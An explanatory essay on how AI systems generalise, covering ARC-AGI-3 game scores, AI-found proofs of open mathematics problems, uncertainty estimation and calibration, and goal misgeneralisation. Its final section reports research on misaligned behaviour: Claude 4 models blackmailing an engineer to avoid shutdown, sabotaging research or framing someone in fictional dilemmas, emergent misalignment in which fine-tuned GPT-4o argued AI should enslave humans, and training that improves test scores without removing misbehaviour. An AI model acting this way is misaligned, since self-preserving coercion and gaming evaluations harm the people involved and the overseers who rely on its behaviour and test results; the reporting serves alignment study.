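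Improvements in the model matter just as much. On the same hidden games with the same standard harness, the scores of OpenAI's models rose from 0.4% for GPT-5.5 to 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra within months. In Rodionov's experiment, using a better model with more reasoning added 36 to 43 points, while switching between the four versions of the agent changed the score by at most about 14 points. ARC Prize reports that Tufa Labs found hand-made tools made an early version of its agent perform worse.

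A harness that supplies memory is different from one that supplies strategy. The provider adapter contains no hints about the games, so a model that scores 99.9% with it has still discovered the rules of each one. People in the human test could also remember their reasoning from the previous move. The adapter score is therefore the better measure of whether a system can learn an unfamiliar game, while the standard score measures how well a model copes when its own notes are its only memory of its reasoning.

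GPT-6 Astra still rose from 35.2% to 96.7% with the adapter when its reasoning effort was set to "none", which should leave little reasoning to preserve. Better handling of the visible history probably explains much of that gain, so preserved reasoning may not be the main benefit.

### What the games leave out

ARC Prize does not regard Astra's result as proof of general intelligence, partly because the games are deterministic and have fixed goals. In a deterministic game, one failed prediction refutes a rule. If a lever instead opened a door 70% of the time, one failure would not refute that rule, and a player would need about 60 pulls to distinguish the lever from one that works half the time, with a 5% chance of error either way. Astra used few actions in the deterministic games but might need many more in games like this.

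The games also do not change while a model thinks, whereas a driving system has to respond to a road closure before it reaches the cones. A player who loses can restart the level, so a risky experiment lowers the score by a few points at most. Designers gave every game a solution that people can find from what is on the screen, usually within 20 minutes. A scientist with a new problem cannot be sure that a solution exists or that the available evidence is enough to find it.

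## What do AI solutions to open problems show about generalisation?

AI systems solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics in 2026. These problems had no published answers for the models to recall, but the models may have recalled everything else they needed, such as techniques and the proofs of similar results. How far they went beyond their training therefore depends on how they found the proofs and what the proofs contain.

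### Multiplying matrices

A matrix is a table of numbers. The standard method for multiplying two n × n matrices takes n³ multiplications, or 8 when n is 2. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with 7. Any large matrix can be split into a 2 × 2 table of smaller matrices, so the saving repeats at every size. The number of multiplications then grows as n to the power log₂ 7, or about 2.81. The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the lowest power of n that any method can approach. It is at least 2, because the answer has n² entries, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2. By 2024 the best upper bound was about 2.371.

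OpenAI claims that one of its internal models has proved that ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, is exactly 9/4. It released the upper bound on October 2 and the lower bound on November 24 (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*).

The proof of the upper bound starts from a way to multiply polynomials using fewer multiplications. Multiplying two polynomials with three coefficients each usually takes nine multiplications, one for each pair of coefficients. Five are enough because the product has only five coefficients, so it can be found by evaluating both polynomials at five points, multiplying the values, and fitting a polynomial through the results. Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026), in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, explain how the proof uses such savings to reduce the multiplications needed for matrices. One step extracts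 three smaller products from the product of a polynomial f and a long polynomial g. Two come from the lowest and highest coefficients of g, and an approximation whose error shrinks to zero makes the third possible. The proof then uses a theory that Strassen developed in the 1980s to find the best way to combine many such steps.

The proof of the lower bound is by contradiction. If some method beat 9/4, one could use it repeatedly to shrink networks that test whether all the words in a list are different. These networks would eventually be smaller than the minimum size established by a separate theorem.

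OpenAI also published a version of the result in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a proof. The Lean version leaves out division, but Strassen showed in 1973 that this does not change the exponent over infinite number systems. People supplied the question and five decades of theory, and they re-proved the upper bound after the October release. Rafael Pass found a constructive proof, and Amanov and colleagues extended the bound to every number system in which division works.

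### An operator with no invariant subspace

When a room rotates about a vertical axis, points on the axis stay still and points on any horizontal plane stay on that plane. The axis and the horizontal plane through the origin are called invariant subspaces because the rotation maps each of them into itself. The invariant subspace problem concerns Hilbert spaces, which have lengths and angles like ordinary space but can have infinitely many dimensions. The problem is whether every linear operator on such a space that stretches lengths by at most some fixed factor has a closed invariant subspace other than the origin and the whole space.

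In December 2026 an internal Claude model from Anthropic constructed an operator on the Hilbert space ℓ² that has no nontrivial closed invariant subspace. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and improved its presentation. Go Check Yourself (2026), in *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem*, describes an outside check, which rebuilt the Lean proof and ran it through three separate checking programs. The auditors also confirmed that the formal statement concerns Hilbert spaces. This mattered because mathematicians already had counterexamples in Banach spaces, a broader class with lengths but not necessarily angles, so even a correct proof about those would not have answered the question.

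### Many attempts and a checker

A system can find a proof in the same way as the refinement loop that Chollet and colleagues identified in the ARC contest: propose many candidates, check each one, and build on those that survive. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^N

A system that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has about a 99.3% chance (1 − 0.999^5000) of solving it at least once in 5,000 independent attempts. This is useful only if a checker can pick out the five or so correct attempts.

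Building on partial results helps even more. Suppose a proof has ten steps and the model finds each one with probability 1/10. Guessing the whole proof works about once in ten billion tries. If the checker can confirm each step separately, the model needs about ten tries per step, or 100 in all. Real proofs are harder to find this way, because a checker can confirm that an intermediate result is true but not that it leads towards the theorem.

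OpenAI has revealed little about how its model searched. On October 6 it published results on 372 of the about 4,000 problems it had given the model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that only ten came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts. By OpenAI's count, 63% of the 372 were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result took 1 to 20 million word fragments and cost $100 to $1,000. If a draft of a long proof takes 100,000 fragments, that is enough for 10 to 200 drafts, far fewer than 5,000.

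The overall rate of 9.3% fits two different explanations. One is that every problem had a 1-in-1,000 chance of being solved by each draft. If the model wrote 98 drafts per problem, it would then solve about 9.3% of the problems, and many more drafts would solve most of the rest. The other is that the model could solve only 9.3% of the problems, and the rest needed ideas it would never propose. The drafts for each unsolved problem would then not be independent, because they would all lack the same idea, and writing more would not help.

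### Where checking is weak

Search becomes much less useful when the checker makes mistakes. Suppose 5 of 5,000 attempts are right, and the checker accepts those 5 along with 1% of the wrong ones. It then accepts about 55 attempts, of which about 50 are wrong. Making more attempts would add both right and wrong answers to the accepted set, in the same proportion.

Only 42% of the 372 problems came with complete Lean proofs. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts and repaired 14 others. Maier reports that the three were all in algebraic geometry, had no Lean versions, and were withdrawn after a sign error was found.

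Outside mathematics, a reliable check may be slow, expensive or dangerous. Nobody can try 5,000 candidate drugs on patients to see which one works. A simulator is cheaper, but the search will favour candidates that the simulator scores too highly, as a planner does with a faulty world model.

A correct proof can also establish less than its title suggests. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026), a survey of 38 of the 372 problems, gives the example of "universal computation" in the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The proof starts with a flow that carries out a computation, then defines the outside force as whatever makes the equations hold. This is much weaker than showing that a fluid with no outside force acting on it can compute anything.

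Checking a proof does not show whether the result is important either. To reach the lower bound of 9/4, OpenAI's model first proved that circuits that test whether all the items in a list are different need a number of components that grows faster than the length of the list. This was the first such bound for a type of problem open since the 1970s. According to *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026), nobody at OpenAI noticed the result's importance, and two outside mathematicians pointed it out.

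### Known techniques or new concepts?

The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) opens with the claim that the same work by a human would earn "an instant Fields Medal", the best-known prize in mathematics. Leech and colleagues judge at least three of the October results to be at that level. But a theorem's importance does not show whether its proof needed new concepts, since a famous problem may be solved by a combination of old techniques that nobody had tried.

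Specialists have identified both old and new parts in OpenAI's proof that ω is at most 9/4. Amanov and colleagues say it contains "new ideas". In *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026) rebuild much of the proof from an inequality from 1981 and a variant of a tool from 1990. They also identify a central ingredient of the proof, a principle for separating calculations that share one of their inputs. Xie considers the proof's key inequality new for this purpose, but finds that the argument follows a template from a 2026 paper by Alman and Li, which OpenAI's manuscript does not cite.

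For the survey, Xie had Claude Fable 5.1 go through most of the proofs, pick out up to three techniques in each, and search the literature for precedents. Many of the proofs mainly apply an established theorem in an unfamiliar setting. One concerns a conjecture of Chowla, that knowing whether a number has an even or odd number of prime factors doesn't help, on average, to predict the same for a number a fixed distance away. The proof uses a 2009 theorem from computer science about which patterns simple circuits can detect.

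Xie judges other techniques to be new, including one in a proof by OpenAI's model. The model proved that five colours are not enough to colour every point of the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Earlier proofs for fewer colours relied on particular finite sets of points. The new proof shows that if any such colouring with five colours exists, however irregular, then a well-behaved one exists too, and it then rules that out.

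Xie found no new conjecture in the 38 cases and no new foundational theory, meaning one that reorganises a whole field. The grades are provisional, because "new" means only that the search found no precedent. At least four of the results had close predecessors by people or other AI systems. For a proof about fast-moving charged particles, the summary of the model's reasoning cites related work by Cheverry and Ibrahim six times, but the finished manuscript leaves it out.

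Even so, the proofs go well beyond what OMEGA found in 2025, when a small model's score stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy. The proofs are strong evidence that models can combine known techniques in ways experts had missed and can devise new tools for a particular proof, but much weaker evidence that models can create theory that gives mathematicians new questions.

### The invention gap

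The ARC Prize Foundation uses the term "invention gap" for an ability it thinks AI still lacks. In Faisal's account of the 2026 contest, the foundation acknowledges that AI can work exhaustively through open problems once someone has stated them formally. Its examples include Levent Alpöge's proof, produced with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require new ideas as well as known ones. In September, it had already said that it was exploring how to evaluate "open-ended innovation", after GPT-6 Astra scored almost perfectly on games with fixed goals.

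The difference between applying ideas and inventing them is hard to measure because it depends on what counts as a known part. Every Lean proof combines the same few axioms and rules, so if those are the known parts, no proof contains anything new.

One solution is to prove the limits of a fixed set of tools. Few fields have theorems of this kind, but matrix multiplication does. In 2014 Andris Ambainis, Yuval Filmus and François Le Gall proved that a wide class of variants of the leading approach could not bring the upper bound below 2.3078. OpenAI's model reached 2.25, so it must have used something outside that class. Amanov and colleagues proved that the ingredients of the new proof cannot give a bound below 2.25, however one combines them. But a model can go beyond one set of tools without inventing a concept, because the missing tool may come from another field.

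Another measure is reuse. If an intermediate result takes 1,000 lines to prove and shortens each later proof by 300 lines, it has saved more lines than it took by the fourth use. Xie has already used a result from OpenAI's proof about circuits with three layers to derive a bound for circuits with any fixed number of layers. Reuse is a better measure of an idea's value than of its novelty, and important concepts can take decades to prove useful.

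Researchers could also train a model only on text written before a certain year and test whether it arrives at a concept that people invented later. The cutoff would ensure that the concept was new to the model, but there may be too little old text to train a strong model.

ARC-AGI-4 will have a similar problem. If a system can check its own answers to the tasks, it may find the right ones by search. Otherwise, people may have to judge which answers are inventive, and the judges may disagree. The designers also have to know that each task has a solution, so they will probably already know the ideas it requires, though these will probably be new to the system.

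A low score would also need careful interpretation. GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks, but did poorly on the games in ARC-AGI-3 until OpenAI changed two settings in the software around it.

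## Can a model tell when its predictions have become unreliable?

The same model can solve a famous conjecture and do poorly at a simple video game, so its users need to know which answers to trust. Most classifiers attach a probability to each answer, but an unsure answer can have two causes. Suppose a classifier gives a mole a 50% chance of being a melanoma. It may be that half of all moles that look like this are melanomas, in which case more training photographs wouldn't help. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty, or noise. It depends on what the model can observe, since a biopsy could settle the diagnosis. Or the training data may have contained nothing like this mole. This is epistemic uncertainty, and more data of the right kind would remove it.

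### Why confidence can rise far from the data

A classifier usually computes a score fₖ for each class k and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

pₖ = e^(fₖ) / Σ e^(fᵣ), summed over all classes r

With two classes, the predicted probabilities depend only on the difference between the two scores. Far from the training data, a ReLU network's scores change linearly with distance, so this difference usually keeps growing. If it is 2 at some input and grows in proportion to distance, the favoured class gets a probability of 88% there, 99.8% three times as far out, and about 99.9999998% ten times as far out.

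*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that, under a mild condition, ReLU networks make high-confidence predictions far from their training data in almost every direction. Neither dividing all the scores by a constant nor rejecting low-confidence answers prevents this. Pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem does not directly cover images, but image networks are often confident about pictures unlike any in their training data.

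If a network instead scores each class by an input's closeness to stored examples, all the scores shrink to zero far from those examples, and each of K classes gets a probability near 1/K. Hein and colleagues achieved some of the same effect in ReLU networks by also training them to give every class equal probability on images of random noise. This lowered the networks' confidence on noise and on images from unrelated collections. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class, which the network predicts when an input is far from the training data. These methods help less with an unfamiliar disease that looks much like an ordinary mole.

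### Ensembles, distances and Bayesian approximations

An ensemble is a group of networks that developers train on the same data from different random starting weights. The networks tend to agree where the data constrain them and may disagree elsewhere. If network i gives a melanoma probability pᵢ, and p̄ is the average, the total uncertainty splits into two parts:

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of the pᵢ

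If four networks all give 50% for one mole, the total variance is 0.25 and all of it is noise. If two give 95% and two give 5% for a second mole, the average is still 50% and the total still 0.25, but noise accounts for only 0.0475 and disagreement for 0.2025. More training data might help only with the second mole. An ensemble of four takes four times as much computation to train and run as a single network, and its predictions can agree and still be wrong.

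A second method measures how far a new input is from the training data, using the network's internal features instead of raw pixels:

1. Record the features z that a late layer computes for each training image.
2. For each class, calculate the average μ of these features and their covariance Σ, which describes how they vary together.
3. For a new image, find the smallest value of (z − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z − μ) over all classes.
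4. Raise an alarm if it exceeds a threshold that, say, 95% of held-out familiar images stay below.

The covariance scales the distance by how much the features normally vary. A deviation of 3 units is large for a feature that usually varies by 1, but ordinary for one that varies by 3. The method can't detect differences that the features don't capture. For example, a network trained only to tell cats from dogs may give a fox almost the same features as a dog.

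Bayesian methods treat settings of the weights like the candidate rules for a new task, and average their predictions, counting each in proportion to its setting's probability given the data. If a model is y = wx and the estimate of w from the data is 2 ± 0.1, the prediction is 2 ± 0.1 at x = 1 and 20 ± 1 at x = 10. The uncertainty grows with distance, as it should, but it doesn't account for the possibility that the true relationship is a curve.

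Nobody can average over every setting of a billion weights, so practitioners approximate the average. They may fit a bell curve around the trained weights, or run the network many times with random units switched off and measure the spread of its answers. Highfield (2026), in *How Science Works*, describes a newer method by Peter Coveney and Wouter Edeling that estimates how uncertainty in the weights affects some predictions without identifying the most important weights. This method has not yet been shown to work for detecting false statements by chatbots. Hein and colleagues also cite evidence that ensembles and the switching-off method, though useful on familiar inputs, are unsuitable for detecting unfamiliar ones.

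### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed in the 1990s, puts a guaranteed margin around the predictions of any model, even a bad one. Suppose a courier company has a model that predicts delivery times and wants ranges that contain the true time at least 90% of the time:

1. Set aside 99 past deliveries that the model did not train on. These are the calibration data.
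2. Calculate the model's error on each one, ignoring its sign.
3. Sort the errors and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. Say it is 12 minutes.
4. For a new delivery with a predicted time of 40 minutes, give a range of 28 to 52 minutes.

If the new delivery's error is ranked with the other 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, which are all no larger than the threshold. A bad model's ranges are wide, but they still contain the true value 90% of the time. This guarantee is an average over all deliveries, so if one delivery in ten goes to a remote farm, the ranges could be right for every other address and wrong for every farm.

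The argument depends on exchangeability, meaning every ordering of the 100 deliveries is equally probable. Distribution shift breaks this assumption. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) tested the effect on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wings. Ranges designed for 90% coverage achieved 90.2% on ordinary test data, but 82.2% when the test data over-represented certain conditions.

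Their repair gives each calibration case a weight w(x), the frequency of inputs like x in the new data divided by their frequency in the old. Suppose 66 of the 99 deliveries were in town and 33 in the country, and the company now expects the opposite mix. Town deliveries get a weight of ½ and country deliveries a weight of 2. The threshold becomes the smallest error for which the cases with that error or less make up at least 90% of the total weight. The total includes the weight of the new delivery, whose error is treated as infinite. In the wing experiment, where the researchers had created the shift and so knew the weights exactly, coverage returned to 90.8%.

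Reweighting makes the data less informative. By a common rule of thumb, (Σw)²/Σw², the 99 weighted deliveries are about as informative as 66 unweighted ones. If a type of address is more than 11 times as common as before, the weight of a new delivery there exceeds 10% of the total, so the threshold is infinite and the range includes every possible time, which is correct but uninformative. Reweighting also requires that the old data could have contained every kind of new case. If the company starts delivering to an island that it never served, calculating the weight would require dividing by zero, and the guarantee no longer applies. It also doesn't apply if roadworks change how long the same journey takes, because the method assumes covariate shift. In practice the company would also have to estimate the weights, which requires many new addresses but not their delivery times.

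### Why no detector works for everything

A separate detector could reject the island delivery before the model makes a prediction. But *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves that no algorithm trained only on familiar data can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs in general. Learning here means that, as the training data grows, the algorithm approaches the performance of the best detector available to it, whatever the unfamiliar inputs turn out to be.

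The simplest case is one in which familiar and unfamiliar inputs can look the same. Suppose a new disease produces exactly the same photographs as ordinary moles, and a share α of future patients have it. A detector that accepts everything is wrong on a share α of the patients, assuming that the classifier is right about ordinary moles. One that rejects everything is wrong on 1 − α. The best achievable error is the smaller of these, so a graph of it against α rises to one half and then falls. But the error of any single detector is

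(1 − α)·(its error on familiar inputs) + α·(its error on unfamiliar inputs)

and the graph of that is a straight line. A straight line cannot follow a bent one. The training data say nothing about α, so the algorithm has to settle on one detector for all values. If it accepts everything and α turns out to be 90%, it is wrong nine times in ten, when rejecting everything would have been wrong once in ten.

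Even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, a detector of limited flexibility cannot trace every possible boundary around the familiar data, so it may have to reject some familiar inputs or accept some unfamiliar ones. Which choice is better again depends on which inputs the detector encounters. Ranking inputs by how unfamiliar they seem, instead of accepting or rejecting them, does not avoid the problem either. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove this with similar theorems in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*.

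Detection becomes possible when the unfamiliar inputs are restricted to certain kinds. For example, it is enough to have finitely many possible training distributions and, for each, a single detector that is close to the best on both the familiar data and every allowed kind of unfamiliar data. Fang and colleagues expect this condition to cover images that clearly differ from the training images in both content and style. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that several of the negative results become positive under a less demanding definition of learning. Detectors can therefore still be useful despite the theorems, but one that works on one kind of unfamiliar input may fail on another.

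### Do language models know what they do not know?

Users of a language model can simply ask how confident it is. A model is calibrated if 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The Brier score measures calibration and accuracy together:

(1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the stated probability, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so lower scores are better.

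*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, asking each question three times. Some were practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Guessing among the four options with 25% confidence would score 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, the same as a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Five models did worse than guessing with 25% confidence. On the unanswerable questions, the stronger models mostly gave 25%, so they could at least recognise when they obviously didn't know the answer.

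Good calibration on one test does not guarantee it on another. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) reports results for 12 models on chemistry questions. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy and average confidence were both 83.8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which matched it on the other test, was one of several models with average confidence of at least 99% and accuracy between 56% and 72%. Part of the contrast may come from how each test asked for the probability. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that, among newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time, while Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated unless the evidence was buried.

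Open problems are a harder test, because nobody knows the answers. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. The model stated a probability for each, then worked on them for up to three weeks with web search, computation and parallel copies of itself. The researchers excluded 13 that were already solved or badly stated.

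| Stated chance | Problems | Average stated chance | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The model's probabilities implied that it would solve about 54 of the 87 remaining problems, but it solved nine. Its Brier score was 0.351, much worse than the roughly 0.09 it would have scored by giving every problem a 10% probability. The model often rated a plausible first step as if it were most of a proof. Its ranking of the problems was still informative, because a solved problem had a higher probability than an unsolved one about 71% of the time. That figure is rough because it is based on nine solved problems, some of which used closely related arguments.

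### What reinforcement learning rewards

One cause of overconfidence is the usual reward in reinforcement learning for reasoning, which *RL-ARC* (2026) gives as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A model that guesses therefore never scores lower than one that admits it doesn't know, and sometimes scores higher. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this kind of training makes models far too confident in wrong answers.

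The reward can include the Brier score instead. A model that is right 60% of the time then has an average penalty of 0.24 if it states 60%, and 0.40 if it states 100%. But Ma and colleagues argue that the weight changes that improve accuracy conflict with those that improve calibration. They report that separating the two goals kept accuracy level with ordinary GRPO and gave the best calibration of the methods they compared. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that models also tend to start RL stating much the same high confidence every time, which leaves little variety for RL to reinforce. Teaching them first to use a wide range of probabilities improved calibration across 16 benchmarks.

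Training for reasoning can also make models worse at declining to answer, according to AbstentionBench results that *PhantomBench* (2026) cites. AbstentionBench mixes answerable questions with unanswerable ones, such as questions that omit a necessary fact. In ConfidenceBench, however, GPT-5's Brier score improved with more reasoning during use, from 0.141 at low effort to about 0.12 at the two higher settings (lower is better).

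Tests may encourage guessing too. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that most mainstream evaluations reward it. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge, is an exception because it penalises wrong answers but not refusals. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that this rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. But Claude Opus 5's rate was 50%, 14 points higher than its predecessor's, because it answered more often when uncertain, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*.

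By December, on a revised set of questions, Gemini 4 Argon's rate of answering wrongly instead of declining had fallen to 4%. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, 79%, but its net score of 67 implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of those it did not get right. A low rate does not show that a model knows much, since a model with only 1.7 billion weights had one of the lowest, 8%, and a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

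### Acting on a warning

A system can decline to answer when it is uncertain. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one loses L points and a refusal scores 0, answering is better than refusing only when the chance of being right is above L/(1 + L), which is 90% for L = 9. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) trains a model to follow this kind of rule, with a sentence in the prompt that indicates how much a refusal is worth. The rule works only if the model's probabilities are accurate. With L = 9, a model that gives each of its answers a 98% chance of being right, but is right 82% of the time, would answer every question and lose an average of 0.8 points per answer.

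Declining also means missing some successes. If mathematicians had let ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra attempt only the 17 conjectures to which it assigned a probability of at least 75%, they would have avoided four fifths of the attempts but missed five of the nine solutions.

More information can resolve such cases, but only if it addresses the cause of the doubt. When the models in an ensemble agree that a mole has a 50% chance of being cancerous, training them on more photographs will not help. A biopsy will help, but it leaves a small wound and the patient has to wait for the result.

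When unfamiliar inputs are rare, most of the alarms that people have to review can be false. Suppose one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of these but also flags 5% of ordinary inputs. People then have to review about 51 inputs in every 1,000 to find about one that is unfamiliar, and after dozens of false alarms they may stop looking carefully. Raising the alarm threshold reduces their work, but the detector then misses more unfamiliar inputs.

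The remaining option is to act cautiously. A car that halves its speed needs about a quarter of the braking distance, but the trip takes twice as long, and a slow car on a freeway is a hazard to others. Penalising uncertainty in planning likewise rules out some good actions, and a system that always avoids unfamiliar situations never collects the data it needs to learn about them.

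## Does trained behaviour carry over to situations outside the training?

A system can predict correctly what will happen in a new situation and still do something its developers did not want. Suppose a delivery robot can plan a route through any building, but every customer in its training data had a red door. It may have learned to deliver to red doors. In a new building where a different flat has the red door, it could take the parcel there without making any wrong or uncertain predictions about the building. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

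### Running past the coin

The best-known example comes from Lauro Langosco and colleagues, who in 2022 used reinforcement learning to train agents on CoinRun, a simple platform game where the agent has to get past obstacles and is rewarded for reaching a coin. The levels generated for training always had the coin at the far end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents could still get past obstacles on levels they had never seen, but they ran to the end and often ignored the coin on the way.

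The reward was correctly specified, since the agent received it only for getting the coin. But on every level the program generated, running to the end earned the same reward, so results on training and held-out levels could not show which goal the agent had learned. If the coin is away from the end in a share q of the training levels, and an agent that runs to the end misses it in a share m of those, that agent loses q·m of the available reward. In the original training, q was zero. With q = 2% and m = 50%, the loss is 1%, which is small but gives training an error to correct. Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in a few per cent of the training levels made the failure much rarer.

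That remedy requires someone to notice that the coin's position matters. Such a detail is easy to spot in a platform game but much harder to spot in a language model's training data, where a set of examples may fit many descriptions of what the model is supposed to do.

### How narrow training spreads

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, paired with answers that contained security flaws and did not mention them. They then asked the model eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile to human interests. Some argued that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. The eight questions were especially good at eliciting such answers, and the rate was about 6% on a broader set that the researchers had fixed in advance.

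Training a model to write insecure code can make it misaligned on unrelated tasks, an effect called emergent misalignment. In a control experiment, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class on computer security. The model learned to write the same flawed code but did not become misaligned elsewhere. The flawed code was therefore not enough to cause the effect, and the model seems to have generalised from the intention that the examples implied.

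Later work supports this explanation. OpenAI researchers found a pattern of internal activity, associated with morally dubious characters, that became stronger in misaligned models, and they reversed the misalignment with a few hundred good examples. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues asked why a model would learn something so general from bad medical advice, when "give bad medical advice" would fit the data just as well. They could train a model to have only the narrow fault, but only by penalising it for changing its answers on other subjects. Without the penalty, the model learned the general fault, which fitted the data with a smaller change to the weights. Training here selects a concept the model already has, as it did when a fixed push towards "Tokyo" taught a model the identity of a city.

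Training on harmless data can also change how a model behaves in other situations. Betley and colleagues trained a model to give nineteenth-century names for birds, and it then acted as if it lived in the nineteenth century, as Terry recounts in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026). The old bird names fit both the rule "use old names for birds" and the assumption that the year is 1840.

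Terry tested whether a model would draw a political conclusion from even less. Terry trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 98 examples in which the assistant named a favourite sports team from a coastal American state, and another on 99 examples with teams from the South. If the models picked up the politics that people associate with these regions, the first should have become more liberal and the second more conservative. Terry then asked them nine questions, such as how much they supported gay marriage, to be answered on a scale from 0 to 9.

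Fine-tuning changed the answers. The original model put more than 95% of its probability on a single number for eight of the nine questions, while both fine-tuned models spread theirs more widely. Both sometimes rated their support for gay marriage at 1, where the original almost always gave 9, and often gave the immigration enforcement agency ICE a 0, where the original gave 5. But the two models' answers were similar to each other and did not follow party lines. For instance, both became more favourable to gun rights and to abortion.

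So the prediction failed, and the models may not have acquired political beliefs at all. The original model usually denies having opinions, and the training examples may only have taught it to state some. The fine-tuning may also have damaged the models. When Terry asked why a model had given gay marriage a 1, one reply was that the answer "should have been a 9". A third copy trained on favourite colours would have helped separate these explanations from any effect of the teams.

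### Teaching reasons instead of cases

If bad behaviour can spread from a few thousand examples, good behaviour might too. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, using a fault the company had found in its own models. In fictional dilemmas, Claude 4 models that could act through tools sometimes pursued a goal by doing something seriously wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

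Almost all of Claude 4's training in good behaviour consisted of conversations without tools. The researchers concluded that, outside that setting, the model fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction, about how an AI behaves in such a situation. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

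Researchers first trained Sonnet 4 on dilemmas much like those in the tests, keeping only responses in which the assistant did nothing wrong. This reduced misbehaviour surprisingly little. The table shows the average rate of misbehaviour on three tests, which involve blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Word fragments | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
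| Dilemmas like the test, right action | 30 million | 15% |
| Dilemmas like the test, right action with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

In the last row's training data, a user describes a dilemma, such as a reasonable goal that they could reach by breaking a rule, and the assistant gives careful advice. The model never practises acting in a dilemma of its own, yet training on these conversations worked as well as training on 28 times as much data that resembled the test.

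Claude had drafted each answer and then rewritten it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without the rewriting, training in the same advice format left misbehaviour at 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that explaining why an action is right teaches more than demonstrating it. The results fit that conclusion, but the rewritten answers may also have shown better judgement, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

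The approaches differed more on broader audits, in which another model probes for many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in these audits, while the model trained on advice did best. Anthropic has seen the same pattern in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such dilemmas. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Training a model on near-copies of a test can therefore improve its result on that test without removing much of the underlying misbehaviour, just as training on reworded benchmark questions can raise a score without a matching gain in ability.

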